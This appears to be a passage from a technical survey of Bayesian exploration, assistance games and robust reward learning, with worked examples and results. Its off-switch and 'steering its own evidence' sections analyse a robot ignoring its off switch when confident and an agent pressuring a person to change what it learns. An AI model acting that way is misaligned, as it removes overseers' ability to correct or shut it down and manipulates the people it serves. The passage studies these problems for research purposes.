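Kolter and Ng set $\beta=2H^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, and prove that the bonus then makes up for whatever the mean MDP ignores:

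1. One more observation changes the mean transition probabilities of an action by at most $2/(1+n)$ in total.
2. The extra return that the Bayes-optimal policy gets from future updates therefore has a limit, and the bonus is at least as large as this limit. The agent's estimate of its return is never below the Bayes-optimal value.
3. An agent with such an optimistic estimate either does about as well as it expects or often ends up taking actions it knows little about. The latter can't go on for long, because each try shrinks the bonus.

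With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal value at all but about

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H^6}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|S|\,|A|}{\delta}$$

steps, up to a constant factor. (The agent stops updating its belief about an action after $4H^3/\varepsilon$ observations.) The bad steps can come at any time. The theorem covers only transition beliefs of a standard kind, the Dirichlet distribution, with independent beliefs for each state and action. Kolter and Ng note that one can turn unknown rewards into unknown transitions by adding states. A coin flip that pays 1 or 0, for example, becomes a move to a state that pays 1 or to one that pays nothing.

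*Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) puts the optimism into the Bayesian update instead of the reward and proves a tighter bound on the number of bad steps.

Kolter and Ng's agent can still settle on the worse option forever. They prove this with two options, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and one that always gives slightly less than 0.75. The agent knows the fixed reward but not the probability. The random error in an average of $n$ results shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so a bonus that shrinks like $1/n$ eventually becomes too small to make up for an unluckily low average. With probability above 0.15, the agent switches to the fixed reward for good.

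This is consistent with the guarantee, which compares the agent with the Bayes-optimal policy, because that policy also sometimes gives up on the better option. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that this less demanding standard allows the bonus to shrink so quickly. The loss may also be small, since the two options in the proof differ by only $3/(64\beta)$, which is about 0.02 when $\beta$ is 2.5.

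### Bonuses taken from the belief

A count doesn't reflect what the agent has learned about one action by taking another. Sorg and colleagues therefore base the bonus on the spread of the belief itself:

$$\tilde R(s,a)=\bar R_b(s,a)+\beta_R\,\sigma_R(s,a)+\beta_P\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\sigma_P^2(s'\mid s,a)}$$

Here $\sigma_R(s,a)$ and $\sigma_P(s'\mid s,a)$ are the standard deviations, under the agent's belief, of the action's average reward and of the probability of moving to $s'$. Neither includes the randomness of the world, so an agent that has flipped a fair coin a million times gets almost no bonus for flipping it again.

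In the running example, A and B each have a standard deviation of 9, and C has a standard deviation of 0. The agent prefers A or B to C if $1+9\beta_R > 3$, that is, if $\beta_R > 2/9$. If the agent sees its reward without noise, trying A or B once reveals the true reward function, and both bonuses fall to zero. A count-based bonus for B would remain after the agent tried A, even though trying A also reveals B's reward.

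Sorg and colleagues base their guarantee on Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability that a quantity lies $k$ or more standard deviations from its mean by $1/k^2$. A large enough bonus therefore makes the agent's estimate at least as high as the truth, with high probability. They prove that, at all but a limited number of steps, the agent is then nearly optimal for the true MDP, not just nearly as good as the Bayes-optimal policy. The limit depends on how quickly the agent can learn under its prior. If the agent knows that the world is deterministic, it needs to try each action only once in each state. With independent Dirichlet beliefs, the bonus shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, as in MBIE-EB, an older non-Bayesian method.

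The bonus can do harm when rewards are hidden. If the agent in the running example never sees its reward, the standard deviation of A stays at 9 no matter how often the agent takes A. With $\beta_R$ above 2/9, the agent keeps choosing A or B and averages 1 per round, whereas without the bonus it would take C and get 3.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) warn more generally in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a bonus that doesn't fade can bias the agent away from the optimal policy. They recommend basing the bonus on expected information gain. This is zero for A when the reward is hidden, so the agent would correctly take C. The designer still has to decide how much reward a bit of information is worth.

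Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, object to adding a bonus to the mean reward at all, because the mean is unreliable when the agent has little data. Their method, published in December 2025, replaces the mean to the extent that the agent is uncertain:

$$\tilde R(s,a)=(1-u)\,\bar R_b(s,a)+u\,E_b(s,a),\qquad u=\frac{E_b(s,a)}{E_{\max}}$$

$E_b(s,a)$ is the agent's uncertainty about the reward and the next state, multiplied by a scaling factor $\eta$, and $E_{\max}$ is the largest value $E_b$ can take. When the agent knows nothing about an action, it considers only the uncertainty. As evidence comes in, $u$ falls towards zero and the agent relies more on the mean reward.

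Ma and Lee measure regret by adding up, over all steps, how far the value of the agent's current policy falls short of the optimal value. Over $T$ steps this is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{|S|\,|A|\,T}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}}+\frac{|S|^2|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. When $T$ is above $|S|^3|A|/(1-\gamma)$, the first term dominates, and no algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. They first prove this for an agent that uses $1/\sqrt n$ as its measure of uncertainty, then extend it to a class of priors that includes Dirichlet beliefs about transitions combined with normal beliefs about rewards. A confidently wrong prior can defeat the method. With $\eta=1$, Ma and Lee construct a two-option problem in which the agent has a positive probability of staying with the worse option forever.

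The formula also discards prior knowledge that might be good. At maximal uncertainty, an option worth either 1 or 19 gets the same score as one worth either 101 or 119, because both have a standard deviation of 9. This matters little with vague priors, but an agent that has inferred its reward distribution from demonstrations would lose much of what it learned, at least at first.

### Tests on a chain and in a cave

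The standard test for these methods is a chain of five states. One action moves the agent a step forward and pays nothing, except in the last state, where it pays 10 and the agent stays put. The other returns the agent to the first state and pays 2. With probability 0.2 the agent slips, and its action has the effect of the other one. The optimal policy always tries to move forward and earns 3,677 over 1,000 steps, but an agent that hasn't yet seen the far end may well settle for the smaller payment. (Sorg and colleagues give the payments as 1 and 0.2, but their scores fit the version with 10 and 2.)

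Sorg and colleagues gave each method three priors. With the tied prior, the agent knows everything except a single slip probability. With the semi-tied prior, each action has its own slip probability. With the full prior, the agent has to learn the transitions separately for every state and action.

| Method | Tied prior | Semi-tied prior | Full prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean MDP, no bonus | 3,642 | 3,257 | 3,078 |
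| Bonus of order $1/n$ | 3,645 | 3,642 | 3,430 |
| Bonus of order $1/\sqrt n$ | 3,645 | 3,642 | 3,462 |
| Standard-deviation bonus | 3,645 | 3,637 | 3,465 |
| BOSS | 3,657 | 3,651 | 3,003 |
| BEETLE | 3,650 | 3,648 | 1,754 |

BOSS draws several models from the belief and lets the agent assume, in each state, whichever model is most favorable. The standard errors are between 20 and 50, so the three bonuses are about equally good on this problem. All three clearly beat the plain mean MDP under the two harder priors. Sorg and colleagues tuned the size of each bonus separately for each result, which a real agent couldn't do. Tuning matters a lot. In Kolter and Ng's test on the chain, with rewards scaled to at most 1 and a horizon of six steps, their theorem requires a $\beta$ of 72, but the best value they found was 2.5.

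Ma and Lee report the highest score, 3,473, for EUBRL with the full prior. Its lead of 8 over the standard-deviation bonus is well within the margin of error, and their figures for the six methods in the table are identical to those of Sorg and colleagues, so this isn't an independent replication. The test is also too short for the optimal rate in their theorem to apply, since with their discount factor of 0.95 that takes about 5,000 steps.

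They also tested the agents on two loops that share a starting state. Each loop takes five steps and gives a reward at the end, 1 for the worse loop and 2 for the better one, but a wrong move in the better loop sends the agent back to the start. Over 1,000 steps, an agent earns 200 if it always takes the worse loop and 400 if it always takes the better one. The mean-MDP agent averaged 233, so it must have spent most of its time on the worse loop. The agent with Kolter and Ng's bonus earned 386, and EUBRL earned 395.

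Counting tries is much less useful when an observation in one place is evidence about another. Sorg and colleagues tested this with Hunt the Wumpus, in which the agent explores a cave of 4 × 4 squares that contains a monster, the wumpus, and possibly some pits. The agent smells a stench next to the wumpus and feels a breeze next to a pit, but can't tell which direction either comes from. Walking into the wumpus or a pit ends the game. The agent has one arrow, which flies in a straight line, and gets 1 for killing the wumpus. Every other step before the game ends lowers its reward by 0.01. The agent knows the rewards and has the correct prior over caves, but it faces a new cave each time, so it can't learn from dying.

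| Method | Average reward per game |
| --- | --- |
| Standard-deviation bonus | 0.508 |
| Bonus of order $1/n$ | 0.293 |
| Bonus of order $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.291 |
| Mean MDP, no bonus | 0.266 |
| BOSS | 0.183 |

The mean-MDP agent usually walked straight ahead until it felt a breeze, then shot towards the largest unexplored area. BOSS turned and shot at once, because it could assume the wumpus was in its line of fire. From the corner where the agent starts, a shot covers three of the 15 squares where the wumpus might be, so a random first shot succeeds a fifth of the time. With a large $1/\sqrt n$ bonus, the agent spent most of its time on safe but uninformative actions, such as turning in circles. The agent with the standard-deviation bonus explored carefully and scored nearly twice as much as the mean-MDP agent, but it wasn't optimal because it sometimes kept looking for pits after locating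 the wumpus.

### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, needs no bonus. The agent draws one candidate at random from its belief, acts optimally for it, updates its belief and draws again. In Strens's version from 2000, described in *Learning is planning* (2012), the agent keeps each candidate for a set number of steps before it draws a new one. The agent still draws unlikely candidates occasionally, so it doesn't give up on an option that might still be the best.

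The method explores without planning to. In the running example with visible rewards, the agent draws $R_1$ or $R_2$ and takes A or B accordingly. This first choice is worth 1 on average and reveals the true reward function, so the agent gets 10 in every later round. However, the agent would also take A or B if it had only one choice to make, even though C would give it 3.

In tasks that restart every $\tau$ steps, the expected regret of posterior sampling over $T$ steps, averaged over the prior, is at most of the order of $\tau|S|\sqrt{|A|T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on regret per step therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so four times as much experience halves it.

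The proof depends on a simple observation. Let $M$ be the true world, $M_k$ the one that the agent draws for episode $k$, and $\pi_k$ the optimal policy for $M_k$. Given what the agent has seen so far, $M$ and $M_k$ have the same probability distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The expected regret in the episode is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(M)-V^{\pi_k}(M)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi_k}(M_k)-V^{\pi_k}(M)\big]$$

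The right-hand side compares what the agent expects from its policy in the imagined world with what it gets in the real one. If the two differ, the agent is taking actions it is still unsure about, and the results reduce its uncertainty.

Because it draws only one candidate at a time, posterior sampling can explore too much. Dimitrakakis's method of planning for several sampled worlds at once amounts to posterior sampling when the sample contains one world. He compared sample sizes on the chain, with unknown rewards as well as unknown transitions:

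| Method | Total reward over 1,000 steps | Discounted return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean MDP | 3,287 | 26.64 |
| One sampled world | 3,166 | 28.50 |
| 8 sampled worlds | 3,358 | 29.65 |
| 16 sampled worlds | 3,376 | 29.95 |

The mean-MDP agent often got stuck in a poor routine, while the agent with one sampled world explored for too long. With more samples, the agent explored less, yet it got stuck in fewer than 1% of runs. Ma and Lee also found that posterior sampling did worse on larger problems, and they suspect that their agent drew new candidates too often.

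The regret bound assumes that the agent sees the rewards it earns. If observing them carries a penalty, the agent never does so, because it plans as if the candidate it has drawn were certainly true. In the running example, its belief then stays at one half, and it keeps drawing $R_1$ and $R_2$ with equal probability. It expects a return of 10 in every round but gets 1 on average, and this gap never shrinks. It would get 3 by planning for the mean reward and taking C.

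## Learning the reward from a person while acting

People who provide evidence about a hidden reward often act in the same environment as the agent. For example, a person laying bricks next to a robot changes the wall and also shows what she wants it to look like. An assistance game models both effects of her actions. In this game, she and the robot share a reward function that only she knows. Fern and colleagues introduced such games in 2014 as "hidden-goal MDPs", and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

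### Reducing two players to one

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, let the person and the assistant each choose an action at every step. The person's policy $\pi_H(a^H\mid s,R_i)$ depends on the true reward function. The assistant's action $a$ can depend only on what has happened so far. A designer can fix the person's policy, for example by fitting it to records of people at work, and then look for the assistant's best response. Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that this leaves a POMDP whose hidden state is the reward function. If $R_i$ is true, the world moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

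$$P(s'\mid s,a,R_i)=\sum_{a^H}\pi_H(a^H\mid s,R_i)\,T(s,a^H,a,s')$$

The person's policy is the observation model in Bayes' rule, so the methods for Bayes-adaptive MDPs apply. But $R_i$ also appears in the transition probabilities, because the person acts differently under different reward functions. The theorem about the mean reward function therefore fails, even for an assistant that will learn nothing. Suppose the assistant in the running example can leave the choice to the person, who takes A under $R_1$ and B under $R_2$. Leaving the choice to her is worth 10. An assistant that averaged her behaviour and the rewards separately would expect her to pick A or B at random, value her choice at 1, and take C instead.

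### Learning first or learning while acting

Many systems avoid the POMDP by first inferring the reward function from behaviour or answers, then optimising its mean. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive plan of this kind for aligning AI, which was to infer human values from a large record of behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise them. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al.) argues for solving the assistance game instead, so that one policy decides both what to learn and what to do.

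In an extension of the running example, the person is away for three steps, during which the assistant can tidy up for a reward of 1 per step under both candidates. When she returns, the assistant can ask her a question, which reduces the total reward by 1 and reveals the true reward function. An assistant that must finish learning before it acts waits for her, asks, and takes the best option, for a total of 9. An assistant that learns while acting tidies up first, then asks and takes the best option, for a total of 12. If C were worth 9.5 instead of 3, the second assistant would skip the question, since the answer could add only 0.5, and take C after tidying, for a total of 12.5. The first would still ask and get 9.

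An assistant that learns while acting can also put off a question until it knows that the answer matters. It needn't ask a customer how she weighs price against time if the cheapest flight turns out to be the fastest. (In the game that Turner and colleagues study, the assistant can prepare for the person's information but can't ask for it.)

Learning the reward first and acting afterwards makes each step much easier to compute, and an agent that isn't acting yet can't influence the evidence it learns from.

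### A test in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, where earlier experiments had fewer than 20. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each wrong one. The assistant needs little knowledge of the plan for some jobs, such as digging the foundation, but a lot for the final decorations.

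Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong, and its reward was noisy because it also depended on what the person did, so the clearest thing the assistant could learn was not to build. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because it gives the assistant a reason to stop the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

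Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from choice. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by combining tree search with a neural network. The network reads the history of play and has four outputs:

- probabilities for the assistant's next action;
- an estimate of the return;
- a prediction of the person's next action;
- for each position in the grid, the probability of each type of block in the finished house.

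The tree search has no access to the person's decisions or the plan, so it uses the last two in their place. The reward is a sum over positions, so the assistant can compute the mean reward of a move from separate probabilities for each position, without listing the $10^{400}$ possible houses.

In the first test, a simulated person working alone completed 71% of the house and took 200 actions. With AssistanceZero's help, the pair completed 80% and the person took 158 actions. With the best version of PPO as the assistant, the pair completed 74% and the person took 191 actions. Switching off the tree search after training made no difference, so AssistanceZero's advantage doesn't come from extra computation during play.

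An assistant trained this way needs an accurate model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models with the recordings. The model closest to the usual assumption that people choose optimally, with some noise, predicted their actions worst. It also finished 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best compromise was a tree search guided by an imitation model, which finished 44%.

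The table shows results with that compromise as the simulated person. The "predictive" assistant does whatever it confidently predicts the person will do next, like a code-completion tool. The "fine-tuned" assistant is the same model after further training on the moves of an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
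| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predictive | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine sessions with the expert, so more data might narrow the gap. Real participants ranked the two assistants in the same order, though, rating AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 and the fine-tuned assistant's at 1.7. They rated a human expert's at 4.0. They particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When somebody broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke the other wrong ones.

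### When to ask a question

The Minecraft assistant learns by watching and can't ask anything. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, study assistants that can, built on large language models (the systems behind chatbots). Their method, REVOIR, compares the value of asking with the value of acting now. If acting ends the conversation, the assistant should ask when

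$$\mathbb{E}_e\Big[\max_a\bar R_{b^e}(a)\Big]-c>\max_a\bar R_b(a)$$

where $e$ is the user's answer and $c$ the cost of asking. Users make requests in ordinary language, so the assistant has no ready list of candidate reward functions. A language model proposes a handful of things the user might mean, scores how well each fits the conversation, and simulates the user's answers to several possible questions.

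The calculation changes if the user can correct a mistake afterwards, because acting then also provides evidence. Suppose that in the running example a question reduces the reward by 1, a correction reduces it by 1.5, and a wrong choice is easy to undo. Asking first gives 10 − 1 = 9. Taking A without asking leads to a correction half the time, so its expected reward is 10 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 9.25, and the assistant should act without asking.

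Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions and on cooking tasks for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. On the factual questions, a version that maximised expected information gain came close to REVOIR in correctness. But with one of the language models, that version and a rule that asks until the uncertainty is low enough both asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. When users could correct answers, only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Language models that reasoned at length without a rule for when to ask sought very little clarification, and more reasoning didn't make them better at deciding when to ask.

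In the cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences, and about 50% without them. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Language models simulated all the users, and their preferences may be easier to infer than real people's. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can stop asking too early.

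### Which demonstration to request

An agent can also ask an expert for demonstrations. In active inverse reinforcement learning, it picks a starting state, and the expert shows what she would do from there. The agent still learns first and acts later, but it takes up less of the expert's time if it picks the states well.

Bajgar and colleagues show how older rules for choosing which state to ask the expert about can fail. One rule selects the state where the agent is most uncertain about the expert's action probabilities. In their counterexample, the first action in one state is worth either 5 or 7 and the second is worth 1, so the agent already knows to take the first. In another state, each action is worth either 2 or 3, and the agent doesn't know which is better. Under this rule, the agent asks about the first state, where no answer could change its choice.

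Another rule favours demonstrations that pass through states where the expert's behaviour looks most random. Bajgar and colleagues tried it in a gridworld with a jail that nobody can leave. All actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert picks among them at random, and the agent never stopped requesting demonstrations from the jail.

Their own rule, PAC-EIG, looks for evidence about the agent's mistakes. For each state and each alternative action, the agent considers whether the alternative is no better than its planned action, slightly better, or better by at least $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$. It requests the demonstration with the highest expected information gain about these possibilities. The aim is a policy that loses less than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ under the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues prove that the expected number of demonstrations needed is at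 most

$$\frac{4\log(3)\,|S|^2|A|^3(|A|-1)^4}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}$$

where $\beta$ is the expert's reliability. This is the first such guarantee for active learning from experts who make mistakes, but it is extremely loose. With 100 states, four actions, $\beta=4$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, it allows about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In a gridworld with 100 states, a version of the rule that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached the same standard within 50 demonstrations of a single action each.

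That gridworld had only two possible starting states, which made much of the reward function irrelevant, and the weighted rule did clearly better than one designed to learn the rewards themselves. When the agent could start anywhere, those two rules did about equally well, as did an older rule that picks the states where the agent risks losing most.

### When the person is teaching

A person who knows that an assistant is watching may choose actions that make her goal clear. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows how much the assistant can gain by expecting this. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the person first. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

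Suppose the person wants the wide shape and puts her block at the side. A standard learner reasons that a perfect expert who wants the wide shape always does this, while one who wants the tall shape does it half the time. If its prior probability for the wide shape was $b$, the posterior is

$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is below one half whenever $b$ is below one third, and the robot then puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. Putting her own block on top would only have convinced the robot that she wanted the tall shape, so she has no way to get the shape she wants.

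Lazarski and Fisac's robot assumes that the person foresees all this. She would put her block on top if she wanted the tall shape, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants the wide one. If the players are perfectly rational, one action is enough to reveal the goal, whatever the robot's prior. Lazarski and Fisac prove that the resulting policies are optimal for the whole game if the person's reasoning leads her to signal each goal with different actions and signalling loses no reward. Checking these conditions takes about as much computation as solving the problem with a known goal.

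The method depends on the person reasoning this way. Suppose the wide shape has a prior probability of 0.2 and the person picks at random between moves that are equally good for her task. The standard robot always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. Lazarski and Fisac's robot is right only 60% of the time, because it misreads everyone who wants the tall shape but starts at the side. It is always right if the person does signal. Lazarski and Fisac answer such doubts by pointing out that their robot responds more to what the person does, which gives her more control over the outcome.

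People and assistants may also have to develop their signals through experience. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies $T$ rounds in which the person's preference can change every time. In each round, she sees the preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and then both see the reward. The paper's algorithms guarantee a total reward of at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall of order $T^{3/4}$. The shortfall drops to order $\sqrt T$ if the two agree on a code in advance. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantees require the person to follow her half of the algorithm, and the assistant can't follow its half without seeing the reward.

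*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps a person who is still learning which options she likes. Methods that interpret her choices as noisy attempts to get what she wants can fail, because she may have picked an option just to try it.

### The off-switch argument

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) considers whether a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot plans an action with value $U$, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. As *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the choice, the robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or let the person decide. A rational person allows the action if $U$ is positive and otherwise switches the robot off. The three expected values are

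$$\mathbb{E}[U],\qquad 0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$$

The last is never below the other two. It exceeds both whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, because the person's decision then depends on something the robot doesn't know.

If the planned action is option A in the running example, $U$ is 10 under $R_1$ and −8 under $R_2$. If $R_1$ has probability $p$ and the person makes the wrong decision with probability $q$, deferring to her is worth $10p(1-q)-8(1-p)q$.

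| Probability of $R_1$ | Act at once | Defer, person never errs | Defer, person errs 10% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 8 | 7.04 |
| 0.95 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 8.51 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The robot has some reason to defer to a person who never errs unless it is certain, but if the person errs 10% of the time, it prefers to act once $p$ exceeds about 0.88. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches similar conclusions for a robot that estimates the person's utilities from a signal she sends. The robot never disables the switch if she is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, uncertainty is necessary to keep the robot from disabling it. The table shows that uncertainty isn't sufficient, since a robot that is 95% sure still acts.

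The incentive to defer therefore fades as the robot learns. Stuart Armstrong noted that once the robot expects to learn nothing more about the reward function, only the mean reward function affects its choices. If the mean value of its action is positive, the robot loses expected reward by letting her switch it off. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

If the robot's posterior is right, the person is better off on average when the robot ignores the switch, since at 95% acting gives 9.1 and deferring to the fallible person gives 8.51. But suppose the robot is 95% sure only because its observation model is wrong, and $R_1$ is true half the time. Acting then gives 1 and deferring gives 4.1. The robot therefore bypasses the off switch when it is confidently wrong, which is when the switch is most useful.

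### Why the agent must not steer its own evidence

An agent that learns its goal from a person might try to influence what she tells it. A Bayesian agent with a consistent model can't expect to gain by pushing its belief in a chosen direction. For any policy $\pi$, averaging the posterior over all the evidence the agent might see gives back the prior:

$$\sum_e P(e\mid b,\pi)\,b^e(R_i)=\sum_e P(e\mid R_i,\pi)\,b(R_i)=b(R_i)$$

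The agent can choose how much to learn, but not which way the evidence will point on average.

Other learning rules lack this property. Suppose the agent adopts whichever function the person names, and option B is unavailable in the running example, so the best possible reward is 10 under $R_1$ and 3 under $R_2$. If the agent leaves her alone, she names the true function, and the agent's expected reward is 6.5. It can instead give up 1 unit of reward to pressure her into naming $R_1$ every time. It then takes A and scores 9 by the function it has adopted. Its true reward is 9 if $R_1$ is true and −9 if $R_2$ is true, an average of 0.

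Taking A without pressuring anyone would have given exactly 1 more under either candidate. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) warns of this behaviour, in which an agent knowingly sacrifices reward under every candidate to push its learning in a convenient direction. A Bayesian agent would know that the person names $R_1$ under pressure whichever candidate is true. If it pressured her, its belief would stay at one half and it would take C for a total of 2, so it would rather leave her alone.

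The paper calls a learning rule "unriggable" if the agent's policy can't change the expected result of learning. Armstrong suggests a correction for rules that fail this test: subtract the expected reward function under the agent's policy, and add the expected reward function under some default policy. With leaving the person alone as the default, an agent that pressures her ends up with

$$R_1-R_1+\left(\tfrac12R_1+\tfrac12R_2\right)$$

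which is the mean reward function. It takes C and gains nothing from the pressure.

An agent can sometimes manipulate what it learns even when the learning rule is unriggable. Suppose A is unavailable whenever $R_1$ is true, and B whenever $R_2$ is true. If the person answers honestly, the agent takes C, for a reward of 3. If the agent can make the person say the opposite of the truth, it will adopt $R_2$ when $R_1$ is true and take B, which scores 10 under $R_2$ but −8 under $R_1$. The person still names each function half the time, so the expected result of learning hasn't changed.

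A stricter condition, which the paper calls "uninfluenceable", rules this out too. It requires the agent to learn about a fact that its actions can't change. An assistance game with a fixed reward function meets this condition, provided the observation model accounts for how the assistant's own actions affect what the person says and does. Such a model is hard to specify. For example, if an agent learns by asking a parent, the designer has to define both "asking" and "parent".

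A designer can also lose the Bayesian guarantee by accident, by using one model to predict what the person will say and another to update the agent's belief from what she says. If the two models disagree, the average predicted belief may not equal the current one, and the agent may choose some questions only because they shift its belief toward reward functions under which it expects more reward. REVOIR prompts a language model separately for each task, so the predictions and updates are not guaranteed to agree.

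## Policies that guard against bad cases

Suppose evidence has raised the probability of $R_1$ in the running example to 0.7. The mean reward is then 4.6 for A, −2.6 for B and 3 for C. The mean-reward policy takes A, which has a 30% chance of yielding −8. A designer who mainly wants to avoid that outcome would prefer C, which is worth 3 under both candidates.

The mean reward doesn't show how much the candidate reward functions disagree. An option that both candidates value at 4.6 has the same mean as one worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −8 with probability 0.3. How much the difference matters depends on the task. "Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning" (BROIL), by Brown and colleagues, compares a car that meets an unknown object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes, but the robot can carry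 on because cleaning the wrong patch does little harm.

Designers also worry about estimation errors, because a planner that picks the policy with the highest estimated return out of a huge number tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Suppose 32 options have true values drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each estimate adds an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The highest estimate averages about 2.9, but the true value of that option averages only about 1.5. The gap grows with the number of options.

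### Three cautious rules

Write $V_i(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under candidate $R_i$. The simplest cautious rule draws a set of reward functions from the posterior and maximises the worst case:

$$\max_\pi\min_i V_i(\pi)$$

In the running example the worst cases are −8, −8 and 3, so the agent takes C. The rule doesn't weight candidates by their probability. If $R_1$ had a probability of 0.99, the agent would still take C as long as its sample included $R_2$. A sample of ten would include $R_2$ about 10% of the time and a sample of 1,000 almost always, so the agent's caution depends on how many samples the designer draws.

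Another rule subtracts a multiple of the variance across candidates from the mean:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_i[V_i(\pi)]-k\,\mathrm{Var}_i[V_i(\pi)]$$

A has a variance of 0.7 · 0.3 · 18² = 68 and C has none, so the agent takes C if $k$ is above about 0.024. The variance also penalises rewards that are higher than the mean. An option worth 4 under $R_1$ and 40 under $R_2$ is better than C under both candidates, but with $k=0.05$ it scores 14.8 − 13.6 = 1.2, and the agent prefers C.

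The third rule depends only on the bad end of the distribution. The value at risk at level $\alpha$ is the highest return that a policy reaches with probability at least $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 0.95, replacing a 4% chance of a small loss with a 4% chance of a disaster leaves the value at risk unchanged. Finding the policy that maximises it is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm does so efficiently in general. The value at risk is still useful for judging a finished policy. In their work on Atari games, Brown and colleagues compute a return that a given policy exceeds with high probability under the posterior, and use this bound to rank policies by risk and detect those that exploit flaws in the learned reward function.

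For planning, the BROIL paper uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst $1-\alpha$ of the belief:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[V(\pi)]=\max_\sigma\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i b(R_i)\max\big(\sigma-V_i(\pi),0\big)\Big)$$

For option A, $R_2$ makes up the worst 30% of the belief, so CVaR is −8 whenever $\alpha$ is 0.7 or more. At $\alpha=0.5$, the worst half consists of the 30% on $R_2$ and another 20% from $R_1$, so CVaR is (0.3 · (−8) + 0.2 · 10)/0.5 = −0.8. At $\alpha=0$, CVaR equals the mean.

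### Trading the mean against the tail

An agent that looks only at the worst cases can become useless. Brown and colleagues mention a car that never dares to merge onto a busy highway. They therefore combine the two aims:

$$\max_\pi\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_i[V_i(\pi)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[V(\pi)]$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the mean-reward policy, and with $\lambda=0$ the agent considers only the tail. In the running example with $\alpha=0.95$, option A scores $12.6\lambda-8$, so the agent takes it when $\lambda$ is above 0.87.

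The combined objective is almost as easy to optimise as the mean. The value of a policy is linear in its visit counts, so a linear program can optimise the visit counts and $\sigma$ together. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous states and actions.

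A cautious agent may need to randomise, but an agent that maximises mean reward never does. If C were unavailable, A and B would each have a worst case of −8, but an agent that tossed a fair coin between them would have an expected return of 1 under both candidates. This is a rather odd kind of safety, because CVaR here measures how the *expected* return varies between reward functions, and an agent that tosses the coin once still gets either 10 or −8.

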